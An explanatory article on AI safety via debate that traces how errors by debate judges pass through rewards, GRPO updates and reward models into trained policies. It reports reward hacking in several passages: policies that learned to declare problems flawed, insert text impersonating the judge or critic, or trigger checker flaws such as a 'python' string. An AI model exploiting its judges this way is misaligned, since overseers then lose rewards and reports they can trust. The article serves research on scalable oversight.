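# How errors by debate judges pass through reward models into trained policies

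## From a debate verdict to a trained policy

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer, or even check, without help. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge gives a verdict on which side is right. Developers can then train a model by rewarding the answers that win, which makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent. Some of the judge's mistakes cancel out during training and do only modest harm, while others become habits of the trained model. Which of these happens depends largely on how the verdicts are used in training.

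### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They take turns making short statements, and then a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximize its own chance of winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know everything about either place, because each agent has a reason to raise the fact that would defeat the other's case.

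The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues supported this claim with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a judge who can check only simple steps can settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE probably extends far beyond what such a judge could verify directly. They left open whether human judges are good enough, and worried that a judge who already believes a falsehood may keep believing it whatever the opponent says. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) write that most theoretical work since then analyses debate with a judge the debaters already know, and largely leaves out how a model would learn to debate.

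That omission matters because debate in this sense is a training method. Irving and colleagues noted that, after training, the agents can stop once they have stated their answers. A user then sees an answer without a debate, so a judge's mistakes during training affect that user only through their effect on the model.

Much recent work uses an asymmetric form of debate. One model, the proposer, gives an answer and defends it. Another, the critic, checks or attacks the answer, and the judge decides whether it is correct. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree with the proposer, whereas other versions reward the critic only when the judge rejects the answer.

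The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer and no critic argues against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces consultancy to a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues and reports that judges do worse under it than under debate when the experimenter makes the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues consider this requirement an unfair handicap. Their "open" consultant argues for whatever answer it produced, which is also closer to what happens when a developer trains a model to please a judge.

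### From verdict to reward

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran the whole process, from debate verdict to trained policy, on mathematics problems at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgments supply the reward.) The proposer reasons in private, then writes out a solution ending in a final answer. The critic, which is the same model under a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a critique, with a word limit set between 50 and 150 depending on the run. The judge is a smaller model that stays fixed during training. It reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes on whether the final answer is correct. The researchers average eight such votes, so if six favour the proposer, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

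From that point the training algorithm uses only the number, so it makes no difference whether the judge followed the mathematics or fell for a confident tone. The number is a proxy reward, while the true reward is what the designer wants to reward, in this case a correct final answer. Kenton and colleagues measured the true reward with an answer key, which they kept from influencing the debate runs. Averaging eight votes reduces random variation in the judge's verdicts, but it cannot remove a systematic error, one tied to some property of the question, the answer or the debate, if the judge repeats it in every vote.

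Suppose the policy, the model being trained, writes 100 answers to one problem, and the judge gives each answer a yes-or-no verdict.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 6 (false negatives) | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 8 (false positives) | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The judge is right 86 times out of 100. It accepts 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The difference between those shares, 0.7, is Youden's index (J), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose acceptances are unrelated to correctness. The average proxy reward is 0.62 and the average true reward is 0.60. These are close despite the 14 mistakes because the false positives and false negatives mostly offset each other, so a designer who compared only the averages would miss most of the judge's errors.

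Adding a critic can change these counts. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. In three of them, adding a critic to open consultancy cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left the share of correct answers it rejected roughly unchanged. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and debate made no measurable difference.

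The simplest way to use verdicts is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights. Using the counts in the table and breaking ties at random, best-of-4 raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to about 86%. No value of n raises it above about 87%, because 8 of the 62 accepted answers are wrong and get the same reward as the correct ones.

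### From reward to update

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the weights, so that highly rewarded kinds of answer become more probable. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The result is called the advantage. *OR Else* (2026) describes it as positive for an answer that scores above the group's mean and negative for one that scores below it. Suppose the judge accepts five of eight answers, with a reward of 1 for each accepted answer and 0 for each rejected one. The average is 0.625, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +0.375 and each rejected one −0.625 (many versions then divide by the group's standard deviation). The update pushes the policy towards the accepted answers and away from the rejected ones, and it pushes as strongly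 towards a false positive as towards a correct answer.

Each answer's advantage is measured relative to its group, which changes how judge errors affect the policy. When the judge accepts or rejects all eight answers, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that for yes-or-no rewards the group's standard deviation sets the size of the update, which is largest when the verdicts split evenly. Subtracting the group's average reward also cancels errors that the whole group shares. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the judge's score as the true reward plus an error, and after the subtraction the only error left is the difference between the answer's own error and the group's average error. Scoring every answer to a question 0.1 too high therefore does no damage, but scoring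 only the confident-sounding answers 0.1 too high favors them whenever the group also contains cautious ones.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) relates this to J. When advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J divided by that standard deviation. With the table's counts, the difference is 0.7 divided by 0.49, or about 1.4, so this judge pushes the policy strongly toward correct answers despite being far from perfect.

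Subtracting the group's mean reward also affects how much harm each kind of judge error does. A correct answer that the judge rejects usually falls below the mean, so the update makes it less likely. Elasky and colleagues argue that false negatives only withhold reward from good answers, while false positives teach a policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable. Group-average training makes false negatives more harmful than that, though they still do less than false positives to promote any particular wrong answer.

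KL divergence measures how far all this pushing has moved the policy from its starting point. It is the average, over answers the trained policy gives, of the logarithm of how much more probable the trained policy makes each answer than the starting model did:

KL = E[ln(π(y) / π₀(y))], with y drawn from π

where π is the trained policy and π₀ the starting model. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. If the starting model used some style of answer 5% of the time and the trained policy uses it always, without otherwise changing how it writes in that style, the divergence is ln 20, about 3 nats. Developers often subtract a penalty proportional to this divergence from the reward, as in the training objective of *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026). The penalty makes movement costly in every direction, whether the policy is moving towards better mathematics or towards a weakness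 of the judge.

Best-of-n also moves the distribution of answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the usual formula for the distance, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) showed that this formula can greatly overstate the true distance. For example, with the yes-or-no verdicts in the table, even a very large n only restricts the policy to the 62% of answers that the judge accepts, a distance of 0.48 nats.

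### Three uses of a verdict

A verdict can be used to reward the debaters themselves. Kenton and colleagues did this, with the proposer as the policy of interest. Each new answer gets a fresh debate, so the judge always rules on what the policy currently writes, and the errors that enter training are the judge's own. However, the proposer gains from false positives and the critic from false negatives, and training makes each better at finding the errors that benefit it. An earlier experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time. Verdicts from such debates can teach a model to argue, but they don't directly teach it which answer to choose.

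A debate verdict can also serve as the reward for a separate policy. The policy writes an answer, other models debate it, and only the policy is updated. Each new answer still gets its own debate. The judge's errors still affect the reward, and if the fixed critic never mentions a type of flaw, the policy can exploit that flaw throughout training. However, a fixed critic cannot learn to persuade the judge to reject correct answers. The research group Arcadia Alignment simulated this setup with best-of-n sampling in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), drawing 50 answers to each question and 50 critiques of each answer. Also selecting for stronger critiques made no clear difference to the accuracy of the chosen answers. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary training runs that a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic must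 train alongside the proposer. The disagreement remains unresolved because Arcadia's main experiments covered only 28 questions and did not update any model's weights.

Finally, verdicts can serve as labels for a reward model. Developers run debates on a set of answers, record the verdicts, fit an ordinary reward model to predict them from the question and answer alone, and train the policy on its scores. Irving and colleagues suggested earlier that a model could be trained to predict human verdicts to save the judges' time, but their predictor would still read the debate. *AgentArk* (2026) uses a similar method. It trains a reward model on debates among several models to score individual reasoning steps, then uses that reward model to train a student model, but its labels reflect the debaters' consensus rather than a judge's verdict.

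This route allows the most kinds of error. The judge's mistakes become wrong labels, and the reward model adds errors of its own when it fits those labels imperfectly. The reward model also stays fixed while the policy changes, so it must score outputs increasingly unlike the initial policy's outputs, which it learned from. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, called such a reward model "stale". *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that for this reason the standard procedure may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. The usual remedy, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is to collect fresh labels at intervals. Until then, no critic examines the policy's new answers, so a flaw that any critic would have spotted can keep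 earning reward.

The same concern applies after training ends. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained research assistant is safe. In the sketch, the developer continues debate training throughout deployment to keep the error rate from drifting upwards. The argument also assumes that the human judgments behind the rewards favour correct answers reliably enough on the questions judges actually face.

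### One decision and thousands of updates

Suppose that five of the eight false positives in the table use the same trick of claiming that the problem is flawed, and that the judge accepts every answer that does so. Someone who consults this judge once has a 5% chance of being fooled by the trick. During training, however, an answer with the trick gets a reward of 1.0 every time, while the other 95 answers average 0.60 and even the correct ones average only 0.90. The trick scores above the group's average whenever the judge rejects any answer in the group, so repeated updates make it more common. If the policy ends up using it for every answer, the proxy reward is 1.0, the true reward is zero, and the judge's accuracy has fallen from 86% to zero even though the judge hasn't changed.

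Kenton and colleagues saw something similar in their runs without a critic. The policy learned to declare problems flawed and to insert text impersonating the judge or the critic. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its outputs contained the impersonation, and nearly all did by 60%. The researchers suggest that such tricks spread easily because a judge's weakness may be the same on every question, whereas mathematical skill has to be adapted to each problem.

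Checkers that compare an answer with a reference solution can fail in the same way, even without a debate. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small model that performed strongly as a checker on a fixed test. When the model was used to provide the reward in training, the policy learned to fool it by outputting a single opening brace or long stretches of meaningless text, and training eventually collapsed.

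Only some false positives grow like this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty checkers, describes one triggered by the string "python" that cut the policy's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not learn to exploit another, which fired only half the time, because it earned too little reward compared with ordinary answers. Reachable errors, whose triggers the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce, are therefore only some of the false positives in a table of counts.

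Debate can make a judge's mistakes rarer but more concentrated. Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognize handwritten digits from six visible pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time, and its errors were scattered across the digits. When an honest debater and a lying one chose the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%, but the remaining successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Training on this judge's verdicts would reward a policy for finding those errors.

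Lechner and colleagues describe a theoretical worst case in which the learner sees only verdicts and never the true labels. For every constant d above 1, they construct problems that a learner can master with d mistakes if the judge never errs. On these same problems, k misjudged rounds force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In standard online learning, where the learner sees labels, k corrupted rounds lead to about k mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly. The bound applies to specially built problems and not to a typical training run, but it rules out any general guarantee that a policy trained on verdicts will err only about as often as its judge.

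## Random and systematic errors in debate verdicts

Two judges with the same error rate can affect training differently. Suppose each accepts 8 of 40 wrong answers. One errs at random, with a 20% chance of accepting any wrong answer. The other errs systematically, accepting only the 8 wrong answers that claim the problem is flawed. A policy in training can learn to fool only the second judge. To predict how a judge's mistakes will affect the trained policy, a designer has to know what the mistakes depend on.

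### What makes an error random

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, draw the line for automatic checkers of arithmetic answers, and their definition carries over to debate. Write x for the question, y for the answer and c for whether the answer is correct. An error is random when

P(mistake | x, y, c) = P(mistake | c)

When a judge's errors are random, every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted and every correct answer has the same chance of being rejected, though the two chances may differ. Both stay constant throughout training, because the policy can raise its chance of acceptance only by giving more correct answers. Systematic errors are more likely on some questions or answers than on others, so the judge's error rates can shift as the policy learns to trigger some mistakes and avoid others.

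Debate complicates the distinction between random and systematic errors because the judge also reads speeches, which vary each time a debate is run. A verdict can be wrong because the critic happened to miss a flaw that it usually catches. If such lapses are equally likely for all wrong answers, the resulting errors are random with respect to the policy's answers, even if the judge always gives the same transcript the same verdict. If the critic tends to miss one type of flaw, the errors are systematic. When the policy defends its own answer, it also controls part of the transcript, so a judge's bias toward a certain style of defence matters as much as a bias toward a certain style of answer.

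### Four kinds of systematic error

A judge may lean towards accepting or rejecting answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on a standard set of mathematics problems, one language model checker produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, while a rule-based checker produced no false positives and 10.4% false negatives. If a leaning raises the chance of acceptance equally for every wrong answer, it satisfies the equation above and counts as random error, with unequal rates of false positives and false negatives. People call it bias because it has a direction, but the policy can't exploit it. Few leanings are likely to be that uniform, because a judge with a low bar for acceptance mostly lets through the most plausible wrong answers, which makes its errors depend on the answer.

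Other errors depend on the question. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one checker without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A policy does not choose its questions, so it cannot select those on which the judge is lenient. This protection holds only if the judge treats all wrong answers to a question alike. A judge with a false belief about the subject will favour the wrong answer that matches that belief, and the policy can learn to give that answer.

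Some errors occur only when an answer has features that the policy cannot produce, or produces too rarely for training to reinforce. In one experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, the tests for a set of programming exercises accepted some wrong programs, but these false positives did not become more common over 800 training steps. Studying the judge alone is not enough to identify these errors, because a stronger policy, or the same policy after longer training, may produce features that an earlier one could not.

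The remaining errors are reachable ones, the systematic false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues built several into an otherwise perfect checker, including the "python" trigger mentioned earlier and one that accepted wrong answers numerically close to the right one. They also built systematic false negatives, including a checker that rejected correct answers written in English. These errors depend on the answer just as much, but they reward the policy for avoiding the trigger, which in the English case it can do by answering in another language.

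### Three hard cases

A tired human judge can make random or systematic errors. If tiredness makes the judge press the wrong button now and then, the errors are random, provided that the hard questions don't all come at the end of the day. If the judge stops following long arguments and goes by tone instead, the errors are systematic because they depend on the answer, and a policy can learn to use the tone the judge favors. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention as a possible source of systematic error in human training signals, along with idiosyncratic priors and flaws in reasoning.

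A judge who always misreads one notation is systematic, but the kind of error depends on how the misreading affects verdicts. Suppose the judge reads the comma in "1,234" as a decimal point. Correct answers with commas then fail, and the policy can avoid this by leaving commas out. If some questions require the notation, the judge's mistakes depend on the question and the policy can't avoid them. If the misreading makes a wrong answer look right, the policy may be able to exploit the error. Automatic checkers make similar mistakes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of software that marks mathematics answers, found that a trailing full stop or a line break accounted for most wrongful rejections. *Checking the Checkers* reports from the same audit that one configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

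A debate protocol can turn the same flaw in a judge into either random or systematic error. Suppose a judge sides with whoever speaks last. If the critic always speaks last and must always object, the judge leans towards rejection. If the critic speaks last but may agree with the proposer, the judge inherits the critic's mistakes, including any systematic ones. If a coin toss decides the order, the flaw's effect doesn't depend on the question or the answer, so the judge's errors are random.

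Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that language models judging debates between two assigned answers favoured an answer according to its position in the prompt. The researchers therefore had the models judge every debate twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. Asking the judge how sure it was did not reliably expose the bias. In a quarter of cases, GPT-4-Turbo remained more than 98% confident even though the swap had reversed its decision.

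### Asking the same judge again

A researcher can separate a judge's inconsistency from its overall tendency by showing it the same transcript many times and recording how often it accepts the answer. If the judge accepts with probability p on each vote, the share of yes votes approaches p as votes accumulate. The majority verdict settles on yes if p is above one half and on no if p is below. Both the share and the majority verdict can still disagree with the truth, however many votes the researcher collects.

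If the judge accepts a certain wrong answer 20% of the time, a majority of nine votes accepts it only about 2% of the time. But if the judge accepts it 70% of the time, the majority accepts it about 90% of the time, so voting makes the verdict worse. Averaging the votes, as Kenton and colleagues did to set their rewards, does not amplify the error in this way. The wrong answer still earns 0.7 on average, but its reward varies less from one debate to the next. For the two judges at the start of this section, a majority of nine would remove nearly all of the careless judge's errors, but the steady judge would still accept the same 8 answers.

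Khan and colleagues ran this test with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Three votes raised its accuracy on debates by 4 percentage points, which removed 19% of its errors, and further votes brought no improvement. About four fifths of its errors were therefore systematic. For consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point, apparently because the judge's inconsistency had sometimes led it to reject the consultant's false arguments.

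A judge can give the same wrong verdict in every vote even when a policy could not exploit the error. A judge model that always picks its most probable output gives nearly the same verdict every time, so repeating the question tells the researcher almost nothing. Its mistakes might still be scattered over the answers without any pattern that a policy could learn. The votes may also agree only because they all concern one debate in which the critic happened to miss the flaw. To find out whether a policy could exploit the error, the researcher has to run new debates about the same answer, and then vary the answer's style while keeping its content.

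### Asking different judges

A panel of different judges could in principle correct settled opinions too, if its members had different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine language models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority label of 100 human annotators. For every pair of models, Kohli measured the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.391, and converted that average into an effective number of independent votes with a standard formula from survey statistics:

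effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With k = 9 judges, this comes to 2.18. Adding more judges of the same sort could never raise it above about 2.6.

The majority verdict of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli also simulated judges with the same individual error rates, including the same difficulty with ambiguous items, but with independent errors. Their majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the panel was unanimous, 9.1% of its verdicts were wrong.

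Rewording the prompt or raising the sampling temperature barely changed the effective number of votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Using models from different companies did not solve the problem either, because the three most strongly correlated pairs were all cross-company. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an equivalent panel with independent votes.

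These were not debates, and the human majority is a questionable standard of truth on ambiguous sentences. But the models also shared errors on clearer items. Where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models still amounted to only 2.67 effective votes. They amounted to about two on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses, as it would in some forms of debate. A designer who uses nine model judges should therefore expect to remove much of their individual noise but few of the errors they share.

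Human panels may do better. Kohli estimates that human annotators supply 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same sentences, although the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, pooling several people's verdicts and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy on debates from 88% to 95–98%. The researchers could not tell whether pooling mainly corrected mistakes by judges or by debaters. AISI still lists pooling raters as an open question for training.

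### What debate judges get wrong

Elasky and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence on debate verdicts. They asked weaker models to judge a stronger model's answers to 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The researchers checked the verdicts against hidden tests for the programming problems and exact solution grids for the puzzles.

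The judges' score is macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for correct answers and one for wrong answers. The F1 score for correct answers combines the share of correct answers that the judge accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right. The F1 score for wrong answers does the same for rejections. Macro-F1 penalizes a judge that accepts every answer. If the proposer is right 60.8% of the time, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

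In the table, false positives and false negatives are percentages of all verdicts, first under consultancy and then under debate.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | False positives | False negatives | False positives as a share of errors under debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0 → 8.7 | 3.5 → 3.4 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 18.3 → 8.3 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 100% |
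| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 | 96% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5 → 13.5 | 4.6 → 3.4 | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 7.5 | 67% |

The experiment was large enough to detect a gain of roughly 3 to 5 points, so any benefit in the last two pairings was probably smaller than that. In the first three, where debate helped, false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points as a share of all verdicts, on correct and wrong answers alike, so the fall among wrong answers alone was larger. The larger Qwen debater was wrong about 26% of the time, so the share of wrong answers its judge accepted fell from roughly 61% to 33%, and J rose from about 0.34 to 0.62.

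False positives remained the more common mistake when Elasky and colleagues included shorter versions of both protocols, without the later speeches. They made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of pairing and format. The balance depended on both the judge and what it read. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, its false negatives (21.0% of verdicts) outnumbered its false positives (16.0%). When the proposer also defended the answer, false negatives fell to 2.5% and false positives rose to 27.7%. A judge's tendency toward one type of error may therefore reverse under a different protocol.

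### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two: the critic was better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw the answer alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarizing them. In the successful pairings, judges did some checking of their own in 88% to 100% of their correct verdicts under consultancy and in 91% to 100% under debate. With gpt-oss, that share fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate. Since there were only five pairings and the two conditions held or failed together in each, the data cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough.

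One gpt-oss transcript illustrates the failure. A program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the correct output was 1, and the critic pointed to that input. The judge then wrote a table of checks that wrongly listed a special rule for zero in the program, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99. In a successful case from the larger Qwen pairing, the critic argued that a program accepted impossible inputs, and the judge found the bug by working through an example that neither debater had tried.

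Judges did their own checking but still depended on their critics. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report that the larger Qwen judge had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it labelled correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The drop is partly because critics tend to fail on harder questions, but the researchers suspect that the judge is largely rubber-stamping the critic's view. However, they also found that the same judge did its own checking in 98% of its correct debate verdicts. The recall figures deserve more weight than this finding, because a model labelled the judge's behaviour and no person has checked a sample of the labels. Based on those recall figures, a good critic appears to replace many of the judge's errors with a smaller set of its own. In these experiments the critic and judge also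 came from the same developer, so they may have shared blind spots.

The critics erred mostly by failing to object, endorsing wrong answers in 7% to 20% of debates. They invented objections to correct answers in under 2% of the logic debates but in 3% to 11% of the code debates, where a false account of what a program does can sound convincing to a judge that cannot run it.

The size of debate's benefit also depends on the comparison. With a simpler judge prompt, the larger Qwen pairing's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the original prompt had made the judge worse under consultancy. Replacing the judge with a model as large as the debaters cut the gain to 3.3 points. When Elasky and colleagues added mathematics, debate beat consultancy on five of the eight combinations of models and subject. One of the five was gpt-oss on mathematics, where debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682.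 But the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, so the critic only offset the drop caused by a one-sided defence.

### Which kinds of error these are

In 89% to 100% of the false positives on the logic puzzles, the judge adopted the proposer's rule and checked that the answer followed it, but did not check the rule itself against the puzzle. In 35% to 70% of the false positives on the programming problems, the judge ran only the test cases that a debater had supplied. Both patterns look like candidates for reachable errors, since the proposer writes the rule and can choose the test cases. False negatives usually came from the judge's own arguments, for instance when it claimed to find a bug that the program already guarded against.

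Elasky and colleagues measured label quality but did not train a policy, so it is unknown whether a policy would learn to exploit these habits. Even if a judge makes half as many false positives, those that remain can include one that is easy to trigger.

Some apparent judge errors may also be errors in the answer key. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks, debate seemed to raise the judge's false-positive rate to 90%, compared with 30% when the judge saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tasks and flagged problems in 57% of the collection. One task required a series covering a range of dates, including both ends, which gives ten entries for 1 to 10 January, but its test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge's decision to accept them was counted as a false positive.

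Human judges in 2024 failed for other reasons. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, two models argued over a question about a short story that the judge could not read, and supported their cases with quotations that software checked against the text. People gave wrong verdicts in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The researchers read all 161 failures and noted every cause they found. Here are the main ones for debates:

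| Cause | Share of wrong debate verdicts |
|---|---|
| The debater with the correct answer chose poor quotations | 67% |
| That debater did not properly answer its opponent | 26% |
| Quotations could not easily show the correct answer | 26% |
| The judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
| The correct answer required large inferences beyond the text | 14% |
| The judge chose the wrong option by accident | 4% |

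Only the accidents are clearly random. Errors on answers that are hard to demonstrate depend on the question, and better debaters would not necessarily remove them. Other errors occurred because the debaters, which were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, chose quotations poorly, and stronger models may choose better ones. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge could not get the decisive evidence from a consultant defending a false answer.

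The model judges in the same study preferred longer arguments, even when these were of lower quality, and any policy could exploit this bias. Debaters became more successful as the researchers raised their target length from 100 to 200 and then 300 words, so the researchers imposed strict word limits.

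## Why random errors mostly average out, and what they cost

When a judge's errors are random, a large enough set of verdicts still favours correct answers, as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. But each verdict carries less information than a perfect judge's, so the developer needs more labels or longer training to compensate. Under some common settings, the policy also ends up less accurate no matter how long it trains.

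### Labels flipped at random

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) studies how to train a yes-or-no classifier on labels that contain random errors. In its model, noise flips each positive label with one fixed probability and each negative label with another, regardless of the item's other features. For a debate judge, these probabilities are the false negative and false positive rates. The two rates must add up to less than 1, which means J must be above zero.

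They proved that a learner who sees only the corrupted labels can still approach the accuracy of the best possible classifier as labels accumulate. Their first method changes the loss, which is the penalty for a bad prediction. Write ℓ(t, y) for the loss on a prediction t when the label is y, and ρ(y) for the chance that noise flips a label whose true value is y. The adjusted loss is

[(1 − ρ(−y)) × ℓ(t, y) − ρ(y) × ℓ(t, −y)] / J

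The average of this quantity over the noise equals the ordinary loss on the true label, so the learner optimizes the right objective on average. But dividing by J magnifies chance fluctuations, and the main term in the error bound grows as 1/J. Such terms usually shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so keeping this one the same size takes about 1/J² times as many labels.

A reward model fitted to the raw verdicts, without this adjustment, estimates the chance that the judge accepts an answer, which is the false-positive rate plus J times the chance that the answer is correct. The judge from the earlier table accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so an answer it accepts half the time has only a 43% chance of being correct. A reward model that passes everything above one half would therefore pass some answers that are more likely wrong than right. However, the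 chance of acceptance rises steadily with the chance of being correct, so the reward model still ranks answers in the right order, which is all that best-of-n sampling needs.

Many reward models learn from comparisons, in which the judge picks the better of two answers. Let p be the chance that an error-free judge would prefer answer A to answer B, and let e be the chance that an error flips the verdict. A wins if the error-free verdict favours A and no flip occurs, or if it favours B and a flip does occur:

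p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

This observed preference differs from ½ by (1 − 2e)(p − ½). When e is below ½, the difference has the same sign as p − ½, so the better answer still wins more often. At e = ½ every pair looks like a tie, and when e is above ½ the ranking reverses.

The ranking survives, but it takes more verdicts to detect. Near p = ½, the share of n verdicts that A wins has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). The flips shrink the gap by a factor of 1 − 2e, so n must grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)² for the gap to stand out as clearly as before. Here is the number of verdicts needed to put the observed preference two standard errors away from one half, when an error-free judge would prefer A 60% of the time:

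| Verdicts flipped | Observed preference for A | Verdicts needed | Multiple of the error-free number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 96 | 1 |
| 10% | 58% | 152 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 55% | 396 | 4 |
| 40% | 52% | 2,496 | about 25 |

Clear-cut pairs need fewer verdicts than close ones, but noise increases the number by a larger factor. If an error-free judge would always choose A, one verdict from that judge is enough. By the same standard as in the table, a judge who flips 25% of the time needs to give about 12 verdicts, and one who flips 40% of the time needs to give about 96.

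A reward model pools verdicts on many similar pairs, so developers don't need hundreds of verdicts on any one pair. Pooling works because random errors on different pairs are independent of each other. Developers still need more labels in total, and each label requires a new debate.

### Rewards with random errors

The same algebra applies when verdicts serve directly as rewards, with 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. A wrong answer earns the false-positive rate, f, on average. A correct answer earns 1 minus the false-negative rate, which equals f + J. Both cases fit one formula:

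average proxy reward = f + J × true reward

GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the constant f and leaves J times the difference in true reward. Suppose 60% of a large group's answers are correct. A perfect judge gives the correct answers an advantage of +0.40 and the wrong ones −0.60. The judge with f = 0.2 and J = 0.7 gives them +0.28 and −0.42 on average, so the advantages keep the same signs but are 70% as large. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that noise scales the gradient by J for Dr. GRPO, a version of the algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation.

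Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so this judge's noise weakens the push towards correct answers more as the policy improves. When 95% of the answers are correct, a perfect judge's rewards hardly vary, and the division enlarges the few differences that remain. The noisy judge still rejects a tenth of the correct answers, so its rewards vary more and the division enlarges the differences less. As a result, its rewards push the policy towards correct answers about 45% as strongly as the perfect judge's.

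### Filtering answers round after round

A developer can also train the policy to imitate the answers that the judge accepted, then repeat the process with new answers. With the judge from the earlier table, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. A policy that starts with 20% correct answers has odds of 0.25. One round raises the odds to 1.125, or about 53% correct. The policy is right about 84% of the time after two rounds and about 96% after three. It improves even though the judge doesn't, because the judge's errors in one round are independent of its errors in the others.

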